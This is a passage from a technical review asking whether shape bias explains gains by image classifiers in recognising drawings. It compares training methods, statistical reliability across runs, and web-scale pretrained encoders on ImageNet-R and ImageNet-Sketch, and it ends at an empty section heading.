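Shape bias may cause some of the gains on drawings, but no experiment described so far isolates its effect. Among networks with similar accuracy on photographs, those with more shape bias recognise more drawings. However, training can improve accuracy on drawings without raising shape bias, and it can greatly raise shape bias while accuracy falls.

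The claim that shape bias helps can mean that shape-biased networks do better on drawings, that raising a network's shape bias improves its accuracy on drawings, or that the network improves because it uses the shapes in the pictures. Comparing many networks is enough to test the first claim. The other two are causal, and testing them would require a method that changes only a network's use of shape. None of the methods covered so far does that.

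### Do shape-biased networks recognise more drawings?

Gavrikov and Keuper (2024), in *Can Biases in ImageNet Models Explain Generalization?*, compared 48 ResNet-50s that differed only in how they were trained. None had trained on images from outside ImageNet. They measured each model's shape bias on the cue-conflict images and its average accuracy on ImageNet-R, ImageNet-Sketch and a set of stylized photographs from SIN.

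They compared shape bias with accuracy using a rank correlation, which is 1 if the networks come in the same order on both measures, 0 if the orders are unrelated and −1 if they are opposite. Across all 48 networks, shape bias had no significant correlation with average accuracy on the three sets. Among the 33 without adversarial training, the correlation was 0.41. Across all 48, shape bias had a correlation of −0.76 with accuracy on ordinary photographs, so the more shape-biased networks were usually worse at the task they had trained for.

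The 0.41 overstates the link with drawings, because one of the three test sets contains no drawings. Networks trained on SIN also have an obvious advantage on stylized photographs. The network trained on SIN and ImageNet together scored 91.0% on them, compared with 37.1% for an ordinary network. The supplement to *Can Biases in ImageNet Models Explain Generalization?* lists every network's scores, which makes it possible to calculate the correlation for each test set separately. For the 33 networks without adversarial training, the results are:

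| Test set | Rank correlation with shape bias |
| --- | --- |
| Stylized photographs | 0.62 |
| ImageNet-R | 0.15 |
| ImageNet-Sketch | 0.08 |

With only 33 networks, a correlation below about 0.35 could easily be due to chance. So the link comes almost entirely from the stylized photographs.

Some pairs of networks show that shape bias alone is a poor predictor of accuracy on drawings. A network trained with noise had a shape bias of 0.51 and recognised 20.0% of the sketches. One trained with DeepAugment and AugMix had almost the same shape bias, 0.52, but recognised 32.6%, the best result of all 48 networks. The second-best network, at 31.2%, had a shape bias of only 0.19, slightly below the ordinary network's 0.21. It scored well because it was trained with a modern general-purpose recipe.

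But these comparisons could hide a real benefit of shape bias. Networks that are better at recognising photographs tend to be better at recognising drawings too, and the shape-biased networks were mostly worse at photographs.

Comparing networks with similar accuracy on photographs avoids this problem. Ten of the 33 networks classified between 74.5% and 76.3% of ImageNet's photographs correctly. Half of them had a shape bias above 0.25 and half below:

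| Shape bias | ImageNet-R | ImageNet-Sketch |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Above 0.25 (five networks) | 37.1% to 46.8% | 25.4% to 32.6% |
| Below 0.25 (five networks) | 30.2% to 36.8% | 18.8% to 24.3% |

The two groups don't overlap on either test. Across all 33 networks, shape bias still correlates with accuracy on both tests after adjusting for accuracy on photographs, with rank correlations of about 0.75 for ImageNet-R and 0.65 for ImageNet-Sketch. Shape-biased networks therefore do better on drawings than their accuracy on photographs would suggest, as the original argument for shape bias predicts.

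These figures come from existing networks rather than a controlled experiment, so they can't show that shape bias caused the gains. For example, the network with DeepAugment and AugMix trained on far more varied images than the ordinary network. That variety could have raised both its shape bias and its accuracy on drawings without either affecting the other.

### Does raising shape bias improve accuracy on drawings?

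Adversarial training usually raises shape bias. In Hendrycks and colleagues' experiment, described earlier, it made the network less accurate on renditions. The generalization gap still narrowed, because accuracy on photographs fell much further.

This is partly because the ordinary network had fewer correct answers on renditions to lose. But the loss on renditions was also slightly smaller in proportion, at 13% of its correct answers compared with 19% on photographs.

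The strength of the adversarial training matters too. Gavrikov and Keuper's networks include a series in which the changes made to the training images get steadily larger:

| Size of the changes | Shape bias | ImageNet photographs | ImageNet-R | ImageNet-Sketch | Gap, photographs to sketches |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 0.21 | 75.8% | 35.8% | 23.5% | 52.3 |
| 0.5 | 0.37 | 73.7% | 39.4% | 24.7% | 49.1 |
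| 1 | 0.45 | 72.0% | 41.0% | 24.5% | 47.5 |
| 2 | 0.54 | 69.1% | 39.3% | 23.1% | 46.0 |
| 4 | 0.62 | 63.9% | 38.9% | 21.9% | 42.0 |
| 8 | 0.72 | 54.5% | 34.8% | 18.6% | 36.0 |

Shape bias rises and the gap shrinks with every row. Accuracy on ImageNet-R first improves by five points, then falls below where it started. Accuracy on sketches barely improves before it falls. Mild adversarial training therefore helps with renditions, while strong adversarial training hurts, as Hendrycks and colleagues found. The last of the six networks has the smallest gap but recognises the fewest drawings, so the gap alone is a misleading measure of how well a network recognises them.

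It is also possible to improve accuracy on drawings without any lasting rise in shape bias. Gavrikov and Keuper tested Geirhos and colleagues' network trained on SIN and ImageNet together, both before and after its further training on ImageNet alone:

| ResNet-50 trained on | Shape bias | ImageNet-R | ImageNet-Sketch |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ImageNet | 0.21 | 36.2% | 24.1% |
| SIN and ImageNet together | 0.35 | 41.6% | 29.7% |
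| SIN and ImageNet together, then ImageNet alone | 0.20 | 38.9% | 26.9% |

The extra training removed all of the added shape bias but only about half of the gain on drawings. The remaining half must have another cause, or at least one that a cue-conflict test doesn't detect. The lost half might have depended on shape bias, but the extra training could equally have erased other things the network had learned from SIN.

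The size of the rise in shape bias doesn't predict the gain in accuracy. Training with mixed shape and texture labels raised shape bias from 0.21 to 0.26 and improved accuracy on ImageNet-R by 4.6 points. Training on SIN alone raised shape bias to 0.81 but improved ImageNet-R accuracy by only 4.0 points. On sketches, accuracy rose by 4.3 points with mixed labels and 6.0 points with SIN. The SIN network is much worse at photographs, which probably lowers its accuracy on drawings as well.

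### Are the gains statistically reliable?

Many of these comparisons rest on one training run per method, so some of the differences could be due to chance. *BiasBed* (Kalischek, Caye Daudt and colleagues, 2023) trained ResNet-50 on ImageNet in eight ways, usually ten times each, to see how much the results varied between runs.

The table leaves out one method that changed little. The cue-conflict column gives the percentage of all cue-conflict images for which a network named the shape's class:

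| Training | ImageNet photographs | Cue-conflict images | Sketches, 16 classes | ImageNet-R |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary | 73.8% | 22.2% | 56.0% | 22.8% |
| SagNet | 74.2% | 20.0% | 59.2% | 21.8% |
| Informative Dropout | 73.3% | 22.8% | 56.7% | 22.7% |
| Mixed shape and texture labels | 74.4% | 28.9% | 60.5% | 27.4% |
| DeepAugment, compression network | 73.7% | 29.9% | 63.5% | 27.8% |
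| DeepAugment, sharpening network | 72.8% | 32.4% | 61.1% | 26.5% |
| SIN | 55.9% | 53.7% | 70.2% | 25.0% |

(The ImageNet-R scores are lower than in other papers, possibly because the networks had to choose among all 1,000 ImageNet classes instead of the 200 in the test. The sketches are from a laboratory set with 16 broad categories, so those scores aren't comparable with ImageNet-Sketch.)

Kalischek and colleagues ranked the eight methods on each dataset and tested the differences in their average ranks. After they excluded datasets made with the same techniques as the training images, no method was significantly better than ordinary training. DeepAugment with the compression network came closest, with a p-value of 0.24.

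This result doesn't mean that the gains on drawings are due to chance. The test covers seven datasets, including ordinary photographs and unusually difficult ones, so it measures whether a method is better in general. It also ignores the size of the differences and has little power with so few datasets. DeepAugment with the compression network beat ordinary training on six of the seven, and the difference was still not significant. Kalischek and colleagues themselves warn against reading a non-significant result as proof that two methods are equal.

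On ImageNet-R alone, the gains look solid. Mixed labels improved accuracy by 4.6 points, while results for the same method typically varied by only 0.4 points between runs. Results are much less stable on the small laboratory set of edge images. The ordinary network averaged 22.6% when Kalischek and colleagues chose each run's final network by its accuracy on photographs, and 32.6% when they took the best test score reached during training. A method could therefore appear to gain ten points on that set just because its authors chose the final network differently.

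SagNet and Informative Dropout did no better than ordinary training on ImageNet-R, although Informative Dropout had seemed to gain 17.6 points on PACS sketches. They also hardly changed how often the network named the shape on cue-conflict images (the cue-conflict score). This is compatible with the shape explanation, under which a method that doesn't make a network use shape more shouldn't help. The four methods that raised the cue-conflict score all improved accuracy on both sets of drawings. But of those four, SIN had by far the highest cue-conflict score and the lowest accuracy on ImageNet-R.

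### Do the training images simply look like the test images?

A network trained on altered images may do better on drawings because some of those images look like drawings. When Shi and colleagues tested SIN on PACS, they pointed out that some SIN images may resemble sketches. If so, part of the gain from SIN comes from the similarity between training and test images, as does the gain from training on cartoons before testing on sketches.

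Qiu, Kan and colleagues (2024) make a similar objection in *Shape-biased CNNs are Not Always Superior in Out-of-Distribution Robustness*. They trained ResNet-50 on 128 ImageNet classes, half of them animals and half man-made objects, and tested it on two sets of drawings of the same classes. SIN gave the best results of the methods they compared. They call this slightly unfair, because the artworks used to make SIN share styles with both test sets.

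Their own method, STAR, uses no artworks. It trains one part of the network on images with altered colours, another on images with altered geometry and a third on both. A further part then decides how much weight each of the three should have for a given picture. The results were:

| Training | Photographs | ImageNet-R | ImageNet-Sketch |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary | 84.3% | 28.9% | 25.0% |
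| AugMix | 85.5% | 36.3% | 36.4% |
| STAR | 85.5% | 38.2% | 38.3% |
| SIN | 84.1% | 38.4% | 43.4% |

SIN and STAR are almost tied on ImageNet-R, but SIN is five points ahead on sketches. This would be expected if SIN contains sketch-like pictures, though it doesn't prove that they are the reason. STAR's 13-point gain on sketches is harder to explain by resemblance to art. However, colour changes can make a training photograph look more like a black-and-white drawing in one respect, without giving it lines or brushwork.

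Other results are also mixed. Cartoon styles helped more than photograph styles with PACS sketches, which supports the resemblance explanation. But Li and colleagues' cue-conflict images were made entirely from photographs and still helped with both sets of drawings, and they helped much less when labelled by texture. SIN also didn't help with PACS paintings after training on photographs alone, although it should resemble paintings most.

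Researchers could separate the two explanations by training networks on two restyled copies of ImageNet, one in the styles of line drawings and paintings, and the other with textures that look nothing like art, such as gravel, foil and wet sand. They would adjust the amount of restyling until both networks had the same shape bias and the same accuracy on photographs. The networks should then do equally well on drawings if using shape is what matters, but the one trained on artistic styles should do better if the training images' resemblance to drawings matters.

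A second pair of networks would train on the same images with labels that name the texture instead of the object. Their training would include just as many pencil lines and brushstrokes but would not reward learning the object's shape, so any improvement on drawings would have to come from exposure to the style.

An easier test would be to train a classifier to find sketch-like pictures in SIN, remove those pictures and train a new model on the rest. If the gain on ImageNet-Sketch remained, Shi and colleagues' concern would matter much less.

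Mummadi and colleagues studied corrupted photographs and, according to Qiu and colleagues, attributed the robustness of SIN-trained networks to the stylization itself rather than to shape bias. Gavrikov and Keuper report that they also designed an augmentation that raised shape bias without improving robustness to common corruptions. Neither result is about drawings, where shape should matter more than in noisy photographs.

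Qiu and colleagues' split between animals and man-made objects suggests another test. They trained networks either on images that kept mainly shape, such as edge maps, or on photographs cut into patches and shuffled, which kept mainly texture:

| Classes tested | Trained and tested on shape images | Trained and tested on texture images |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Animals | 68% | 75% |
| Man-made objects | 72% | 64% |

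Shape was the better cue for objects and texture for animals, which matches the preferences Baker and colleagues found in VGG-19. If networks improve on drawings because they use shape more, the size of the gain should differ between animals and objects. It could be larger for objects, whose shapes are more informative, or for animals, for which ordinary networks use shape least. If networks improve because they are familiar with pencil lines, the gain should be more even across the two groups. Qiu and colleagues report their drawing scores only as overall averages, so their results can't show which explanation is right.

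### Preferring shape and recognising shape

Because shape bias measures only preference, training can raise it while making a network worse at recognising shapes. Suppose that two invented networks classify 1,000 cue-conflict images:

| | Shape answers | Texture answers | Neither | Shape bias |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Network A | 300 | 500 | 200 | 37.5% |
| Network B | 240 | 60 | 700 | 80% |

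Network B has more than twice the shape bias of Network A but recognises fewer shapes. If training turned A into B, reporting only shape bias would make the change look like a large improvement. On a line drawing, which has little texture to compete with shape, B would probably do worse than A.

A simple remedy is to report the share of all images for which the network names the shape, as Hermann and colleagues did. In Kalischek and colleagues' experiments, SIN training raised this share from 22.2% to 53.7%, so by this measure it does more than suppress texture. But the share also depends on how much the network relies on texture. A network that can recognise a cat's outline may still answer "elephant" if the cat has elephant skin, and it would name the shape more often if it merely learned to ignore the skin.

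### Visual anagrams

*Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models* (Doshi, Konkle and colleagues, 2025) introduced a test of shape recognition on which networks can't improve their scores by suppressing texture. It used an image generator to make sets of 16 square tiles that form one animal, such as a wolf, in one arrangement and a different animal, such as an elephant, in another. Since the two pictures share every tile, a network can tell them apart only by how the tiles fit together.

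The network chooses among nine animals and gets credit for a pair only if it names both correctly. If $x_i^{(1)}$ and $x_i^{(2)}$ are the two pictures in pair $i$, with correct labels $y_i^{(1)}$ and $y_i^{(2)}$, the configural shape score is

$$\text{CSS} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbf{1}\left[f(x_i^{(1)})=y_i^{(1)} \text{ and } f(x_i^{(2)})=y_i^{(2)}\right]$$

Here $f$ is the network, $N$ is the number of pairs, and the bracket is 1 when both answers are right and 0 otherwise. Guessing would score about 1.2%. A network that always answered "wolf" for a given set of tiles would score zero, even if it relied much more on shape than on texture.

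An ordinary ResNet-50 got 12 of the 72 pairs right, or 16.7%. BagNets, which can't relate distant parts of an image, got between one and four pairs right. This suggests that a network can't solve the task using only the borders between neighbouring tiles. The best networks, which had broader pretraining, came close to human performance.

Doshi and colleagues then looked at three methods known to raise shape bias: training on stylized images, adversarial training, and keeping only the most active units in each layer. All three raised shape bias substantially but improved the configural score little or not at all. So a network can become much more shape-biased without getting better at recognising how an object's parts fit together.

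That matters for drawings because an artist may simplify every local contour and still keep the overall arrangement. Baker and colleagues' experiments with scrambled silhouettes had already suggested that ImageNet networks rely on local curves, and the anagram results suggest that training on SIN doesn't change this much. A SIN network could still do better on drawings, but more likely by making better use of local contours than by using their overall arrangement.

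The test is limited to nine categories, all of them animals, for which shape may be the less useful cue. The generator was instructed to produce paintings with a simple black paint texture on a grey background, so networks trained on photographs may fail partly because the pictures look unfamiliar. Unfamiliarity is less likely to explain the results for SIN networks, which were trained on painted textures and still hardly improved. With 72 pairs, a difference of three or four points is only two or three pairs, so the test could miss a small gain. Doshi and colleagues also didn't test the networks on ImageNet-Sketch or ImageNet-R, and it is still unknown whether the configural score predicts accuracy on drawings better than shape bias does.

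### Changing shape bias without retraining

A network's shape bias also depends on how sharp the test images are. In *Low-Pass Filtering Improves Behavioral Alignment of Vision Models*, Wolff, Klein and colleagues (2026) blurred the cue-conflict images and showed them to networks that were already trained. One was a large vision transformer trained on captioned images from the web. Its shape bias was 0.60 on the original images and rose as the blur increased.

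The network's weights didn't change, so it hadn't learned anything new about shape. Blurring removed fine texture and left the network with little but shape to use. This is a problem for studies that treat a higher shape bias as evidence of better shape recognition. More favourably, the network may already have been able to recognise many of the shapes but relied mainly on texture when it was available. Hermann and colleagues reached a similar conclusion from their networks' internal outputs.

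Wolff and colleagues argue that the blur makes the comparison with people fairer. The human eye and early visual processing also filter out fine detail, especially when an image appears for only 200 milliseconds. On this view, part of the measured difference between people and networks comes from the detail they receive rather than how they process it.

Blurring is unlikely to help networks recognise line drawings. A pencil line may be only a pixel or two wide at the resolution these networks use, and a strong blur would spread it into the white paper. Testing the same networks on blurred copies of ImageNet-Sketch would show whether blurring lowers their accuracy. If accuracy fell while shape bias rose, that would be direct evidence that greater shape bias does not always improve sketch recognition.

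### Is the original measurement of texture bias wrong?

*ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture* (2025) rejects Geirhos and colleagues' conclusion from the cue-conflict test. Burgert and colleagues suppress shape, texture or colour in turn and measure how much accuracy falls, instead of making two cues compete. They conclude that convolutional networks rely mainly on local shape (small pieces of contour) rather than on texture.

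If they are right, ImageNet networks fail on drawings for some reason other than ignoring contours. The cause may be that contours in drawings look different from those in photographs, or that small pieces of contour aren't enough without the rest of the object. Making a network ignore texture would then help less than teaching it to recognise drawn lines or the arrangement of parts.

Defenders of the cue-conflict test can reply that removing a cue shows how much a network relies on it, while a conflict shows which cue determines its answer when both are present. A network could rely on local contours to classify photographs and still classify a cat with elephant skin as an elephant. Suppressing a cue also makes an image unfamiliar in other ways, which is why Geirhos and colleagues used cue-conflict images rather than silhouettes and edge maps.

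Doshi and colleagues found that masking the background texture in cue-conflict images raised shape bias about as much as training on stylized images did, so the score partly reflects texture outside the object. They still consider shape bias useful for comparing which cue networks prefer, and across 86 networks it had a correlation of 0.64 with the configural score.

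## How do gains from broader pretraining data compare?

Pretraining on images from the wider web improves accuracy on drawings far more than any shape-oriented method. In the fairest comparison, which used the same ResNeXt-101 network, about a billion Instagram images added 33.3 percentage points on ImageNet-R, while the best combination of augmentations added 9.6. Ten times as many labelled ImageNet images added only about one point to a ResNet-50, so the number of images isn't the main factor. Networks pretrained on the web may be better at recognising shapes, but a higher shape bias doesn't seem to fully explain their scores.

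### More labelled images, Instagram and larger networks

Hendrycks and colleagues tested pretraining and network size alongside the augmentations described earlier. Their first source of extra data was ImageNet-21K, the larger collection that ordinary ImageNet belongs to, with about 14 million labelled images in 21,000 classes. Their second was about a billion Instagram images, with hashtags as labels. A network pretrained on these was then trained further on ordinary ImageNet. The table gives error rates:

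| Network | Pretraining | Photographs, 200 classes | ImageNet-R | Gap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ResNet-50 | ImageNet | 7.9% | 63.9% | 56.0 |
| ResNet-50 | ImageNet-21K | 7.0% | 62.8% | 55.8 |
| ResNet-152 | ImageNet | 6.8% | 58.7% | 51.9 |
| ResNeXt-101 | ImageNet | 6.2% | 57.5% | 51.3 |
| ResNeXt-101 | Instagram | 4.1% | 24.2% | 20.1 |

Pretraining on ImageNet-21K removed about 11% of ResNet-50's mistakes on photographs but less than 2% of its mistakes on renditions. It also helped on harder photographs. On ImageNet-C, a collection of corrupted photographs, average error fell from 76.7 to 65.8, a bigger improvement than style transfer gave. On ImageNet-A, a set of photographs chosen because they are difficult for a ResNet-50, accuracy rose from 2.2% to 11.4%.

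Pretraining on Instagram images reduced ResNeXt-101's errors by a third on photographs and by 58% on renditions. (The paper's text gives the improvement on renditions as 37.5%, but its error rates differ by 33.3 percentage points.) A real improvement on drawings should lower the error on renditions and narrow the gap between renditions and photographs, and this pretraining did both.

The two experiments differ in the network, the kind of label and the content of the images, so the amount of data may not be the only reason that pretraining on a thousand times more data helped while ten times more didn't. Hendrycks and colleagues point out that artistic renditions are common on Instagram, while ImageNet's collection rules excluded them.

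ResNeXt-101 recognised renditions much better with Instagram pretraining, which gave an error rate of 24.2%, than with DeepAugment and AugMix, which gave 47.9%. The augmentations worked better on corrupted photographs, where the average error was 44.5, compared with 51.7 for Instagram pretraining. The paper's abstract says that its augmentations outperform a model pretrained on 1,000 times more labelled data, which is true for corrupted photographs but not for renditions.

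A larger network also helps. ResNet-152 has 60 million parameters, compared with 25.5 million for ResNet-50, and its error on renditions is 5.2 percentage points lower. Style transfer and AugMix give about the same gain, but here it comes without any attempt to change which cues the network uses.

Higher accuracy on photographs doesn't always mean higher accuracy on renditions, though. When Hendrycks and colleagues added a self-attention module called SE to three of the larger networks, each made fewer mistakes on photographs but more on renditions, by 0.3 to 1.6 points.

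### Learning from captions

Hashtags are crude text labels. In 2021, OpenAI released CLIP, which learns from images paired with full captions. It uses contrastive learning, as in the silhouette experiments described earlier, but matches each picture with its caption instead of an altered copy of the picture.

CLIP trains two networks together. One turns an image into a list of numbers, and the other does the same for a piece of text. Suppose a training batch has $N$ images with captions, and let $u_i$ and $v_i$ be the outputs for image $i$ and its caption. The loss for that image is

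$$-\log\frac{\exp(u_i\cdot v_i/\tau)}{\sum_{j=1}^{N}\exp(u_i\cdot v_j/\tau)}$$

where $\tau$ controls how strongly the loss penalises near misses. The loss is small when the image's output is much closer to its own caption than to the other captions in the batch. A second loss does the same in the other direction, matching each caption to its image.

The trained model can classify pictures without further training, which is called zero-shot classification. OpenAI's *CLIP* explains that the user only has to supply the names of the categories. To sort pictures into horses and guitars, for example, the text network processes a short phrase about each, such as "a photo of a horse", and the model chooses the phrase whose output is closest to the output for the picture.

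Captions might help with drawings because people use the word "horse" for a photograph of a horse, a cartoon horse and a wooden toy horse. If the training set contains all three, the loss pulls the model's outputs for them towards similar text, although the pictures share little except shape. ImageNet's labels could do the same in principle, but almost all of its images are photographs.

CLIP matched the original ResNet-50's accuracy on ImageNet photographs without using any of ImageNet's 1.28 million training images, but the two kinds of model perform very differently on other pictures. The accuracy of the ordinary ResNet-50 that Gavrikov and Keuper tested fell from 76.2% on photographs to 36.2% on ImageNet-R and 24.1% on ImageNet-Sketch.

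*Interpreting CLIP* (2023) measured this difference on five test sets that depart from ImageNet, including ImageNet-R and ImageNet-Sketch. Its measure was effective robustness, which is how much better a model does on unusual images than expected from its ImageNet accuracy. Most zero-shot CLIP models had high effective robustness. Networks trained on ImageNet with ordinary labels had none, and typically lost more than half of their ImageNet accuracy on the other sets.

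The same paper controls for the effect of captions by including CLIP models trained on ImageNet-Captions, which pairs ImageNet photographs with text. These models had no effective robustness either, so learning from captions is not enough to produce the gain, and the images themselves must matter. However, ImageNet-Captions is much smaller than the web collections, so this control can't show whether the gain depends on the number of images or their variety.

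### Current scores on drawings

Recent comparisons mostly use a linear probe. Researchers freeze a pretrained network (often called an encoder), train only a simple classifier on its outputs using ImageNet's photographs, and test the result on drawings. The network can therefore have learned from drawings only during pretraining.

*DINOv3* (2025) tested the strongest publicly available encoders this way. DINOv3, from Meta, is a vision transformer with seven billion parameters that learns from images alone, without labels or captions. Perception Encoder, also from Meta, and Google's SigLIP 2 learn from captions in much the same way as CLIP:

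| Encoder | Learns from | ImageNet photographs | ImageNet-R | ImageNet-Sketch |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Perception Encoder | Images and text | 89.3% | 92.2% | 71.9% |
| SigLIP 2 | Images and text | 89.1% | 92.2% | 71.8% |
| DINOv3 | Images | 88.4% | 91.1% | 71.3% |
| AIMv2 | Images and text | 87.9% | 82.3% | 67.1% |
| EVA-CLIP | Images and text | 87.9% | 85.2% | 64.0% |
| DINOv2 | Images | 87.3% | 81.1% | 65.4% |
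| Web-DINO | Images | 85.9% | 75.6% | 64.0% |
| Franca | Images | 84.8% | 67.6% | 49.5% |

The best of these encoders misclassify about 8% of renditions, the same error rate as an ordinary ResNet-50 on photographs of the same classes. Their accuracy is about 17 points lower on sketches than on photographs, compared with a drop of 52 points for an ordinary ResNet-50 and 43 for one trained with DeepAugment and AugMix.

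Captions don't seem to be necessary for these gains. DINOv3, which was trained without them, comes within about one point of the best caption-trained encoders on both ImageNet-R and ImageNet-Sketch. Its predecessor, DINOv2, scored ten points lower on ImageNet-R and six points lower on ImageNet-Sketch.

Model size doesn't explain the ranking either. EVA-CLIP is by far the largest network in the table, with 18 billion parameters, but it scores about six points below DINOv3 on ImageNet-R and seven below on ImageNet-Sketch. DINOv3 and Web-DINO are the same size and both learn from images alone, yet they are more than 15 points apart on ImageNet-R.

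The top three encoders are within 0.6 points of each other on ImageNet-Sketch, although they were trained differently. Perhaps they are close to the limit of what the test can measure. As described earlier, ImageNet-Sketch has some wrong labels and inherits ImageNet's near-synonyms and overlapping classes, so even a perfect recogniser of drawings would lose points.

One team produced all of these figures with the same procedure, so the encoders are easy to compare with each other. They are harder to compare with older results because *DINOv3* used images 448 or 512 pixels across, while Gavrikov and Keuper tested their ResNet-50s at 224. Higher resolution probably helps with thin pencil lines, so it may explain some of the difference.

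### Separating the data from the network

The encoders in the table are also much larger than a ResNet-50, and size affects their accuracy more than it did for Hendrycks and colleagues' networks. *Accessing Vision Foundation Models via ImageNet-1K* gives results for three sizes of DINOv2, which was trained on 142 million images. From the small version to the large one, accuracy rises from 53.4% to 74.6% on ImageNet-R and from 40.2% to 59.4% on ImageNet-Sketch. Part of a giant transformer's gain over a ResNet-50 therefore comes from the larger network rather than the broader data.

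The small version of DINOv2 allows a better comparison, because it is about the same size as a ResNet-50. The closest match among Gavrikov and Keuper's networks is a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet alone with a modern general-purpose recipe:

| Network | Training images | ImageNet photographs | ImageNet-R | ImageNet-Sketch |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ResNet-50, modern recipe | ImageNet | 80.3% | 41.6% | 28.4% |
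| DINOv2, small | 142 million | 81.2% | 53.4% | 40.2% |

The two are within a point of each other on photographs, but DINOv2 is almost 12 points ahead on both sets of drawings. Pretraining data isn't the only remaining difference between them, since DINOv2 is a transformer and the other network is convolutional, and the small DINOv2 was trained to match the outputs of a much larger version.

The small DINOv2's lead shrinks to about seven points when it is compared with the best ImageNet-only ResNet-50 on drawings, which was trained with DeepAugment and AugMix. For ResNeXt-101, Instagram pretraining led augmentation by almost 24 points. That lead may be larger because larger networks can make more use of varied data, but Instagram's images may also be more useful than DINOv2's for recognising renditions.

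*DINOv2* (2023) adds some results for large transformers trained on less varied data. All of them are linear probes at the same resolution:

| Method | Network | Training images | ImageNet-R | ImageNet-Sketch |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MAE | ViT-H | ImageNet | 34.4% | 21.9% |
| DINO | ViT-B | ImageNet | 37.0% | 25.5% |
| iBOT | ViT-L | ImageNet-22K | 51.0% | 38.5% |
| OpenCLIP | ViT-G | Two billion captioned web images | 87.8% | 66.4% |

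MAE and DINO learned from ImageNet's images without labels, and neither does much better on drawings than an ordinary ResNet-50. MAE's network is more than 20 times as large as a ResNet-50, so a large transformer isn't enough without broader data. (Linear probes tend to understate MAE, whose outputs usually need further training before they are useful for classification.)

Hendrycks and colleagues found that pretraining on ImageNet-21K improved a ResNet-50 by one point on drawings. iBOT, pretrained on ImageNet-22K, which is roughly the same collection under another name, is 13 or 14 points ahead of DINO on drawings. iBOT also has a larger network and a different training method, so the extra images may account for only part of its lead. Still, the result from one ResNet-50 is not enough to conclude that images of this kind can't help.

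### Passing on the gain through ImageNet's photographs

*Accessing Vision Foundation Models via ImageNet-1K* (2024) introduced Proteus, a form of distillation in which a student network learns to imitate DINOv2. The student trains only on ImageNet's 1.2 million images, but it does about as well on drawings as DINOv2:

| Network size | Model | ImageNet photographs | ImageNet-R | ImageNet-Sketch |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
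| Small | DINOv2 | 81.2% | 53.4% | 40.2% |
| Small | Proteus | 81.8% | 51.0% | 39.8% |
| Medium | DINOv2 | 83.4% | 63.9% | 50.5% |
| Medium | Proteus | 84.9% | 63.4% | 51.0% |
| Large | DINOv2 | 86.3% | 74.6% | 59.4% |
| Large | Proteus | 86.2% | 73.9% | 59.8% |

So a network can become good at recognising drawings while training almost entirely on photographs, provided it is trained to match the outputs of a suitable model. DINOv2's output for a photograph of a horse must contain information about horses that also applies to drawings, and the student network learns to reproduce that output.

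This bears on the dispute over whether networks need training images with something like pencil lines in them. The Proteus student was trained on almost no renditions, because ImageNet contains so few. Mayilvahanan and colleagues found that these few made no significant difference to ordinary training, but they might matter more in distillation, where the student learns to copy the teacher's whole output for each picture. Repeating the experiment on ImageNet without its renditions would show whether they do.

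The result doesn't show how the teacher acquired the information, or that the information is about shape. Shape is the obvious candidate, since it is most of what a photograph and a line drawing share. A first test would be to compare the shape bias of two matched students, one with DINOv2 as its teacher and one trained on ordinary labels.

### The gains on one scale

The next table puts both kinds of gain in percentage points of accuracy. Each figure is relative to a baseline on the same test set, and the last column says what else changed:

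| Change | Network | ImageNet-R | ImageNet-Sketch | Other differences |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| **No extra images** | | | | |
| Mixed shape and texture labels | ResNet-50 | +4.6 | +4.3 | Few |
| SIN and ImageNet together | ResNet-50 | +5.4 | +5.6 | Few |
| Colour distortion, blur and noise | ResNet-50 | – | +7.4 | Few |
| DeepAugment and AugMix | ResNet-50 | +10.6 | +8.5 | Few |
| DeepAugment and AugMix | ResNeXt-101 | +9.6 | – | Few |
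| Modern training recipe | ResNet-50 | +5.5 | +4.4 | Several training settings |
| Larger network | ResNet-152 over ResNet-50 | +5.2 | – | Few |
| **Extra images** | | | | |
| ImageNet-21K | ResNet-50 | +1.1 | – | Few |
| Instagram | ResNeXt-101 | +33.3 | – | Hashtags as labels |
| DINOv2's 142 million images | Small transformer over modern ResNet-50 | +11.8 | +11.8 | Network type, large teacher |
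| OpenCLIP's two billion images | ViT-G over DINO's ViT-B | +50.8 | +40.9 | Size, captions |
| DINOv3 | Seven-billion-parameter transformer over ordinary ResNet-50 | +54.9 | +47.2 | Almost everything |

The two ResNeXt-101 rows share a network, baseline, test set and research team, so they can be compared fairly. Pretraining on Instagram images gave about three and a half times the gain from augmentation. The ResNet-50 rows for ImageNet-21K and DeepAugment with AugMix are equally well matched, but there augmentation gave about ten times the gain from pretraining. Whether broader pretraining data or augmentation looks better therefore depends on which images the extra data contains.

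The last two rows show what someone would gain in practice by switching to a modern encoder. They are poor evidence about the effect of data alone, because the encoders are much larger than the networks they are compared with.

The augmentations need only ImageNet and some extra computation, while the Instagram network needed about 1,000 times as many labelled images. For someone training a small network from scratch, a gain of eight to eleven points makes the augmentations worth using. Someone who can download a pretrained encoder has much less reason to use them.

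### Pretraining and PACS

On PACS, pretraining on photographs alone makes a large difference. In Narayanan and colleagues' comparison, a ResNet-50 trained from random weights correctly classified 29.1% of paintings, 39.2% of cartoons and 24.0% of sketches. With ImageNet pretraining and careful tuning, Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz's ResNet-50 reached 84.7%, 80.8% and 79.3%. For each test domain, both networks trained on the other three.

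Some of that difference comes from tuning, since the networks without pretraining seem to have been badly trained. Even so, gains of 40 to 55 points are much larger than those from shape-oriented methods in the same protocol, which were mostly below ten. PACS has only about 10,000 images, too few to teach a large network much about objects in general, so pretraining on a million photographs helps a lot. A network already trained on those photographs gains much less from another 13 million, at least on Hendrycks and colleagues' evidence.

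Backbones pretrained on web data have less room to improve under this protocol, because a well-tuned ImageNet backbone is already within 15 to 21 points of a perfect score on these three domains. Training on PACS photographs alone would be a harder test, since an ordinary ResNet-50 trained that way recognised only 36.7% of sketches and 34.3% of cartoons. If a web-pretrained backbone did well on that test, drawings in its pretraining data might still be the reason.

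### Do these networks rely on shape?

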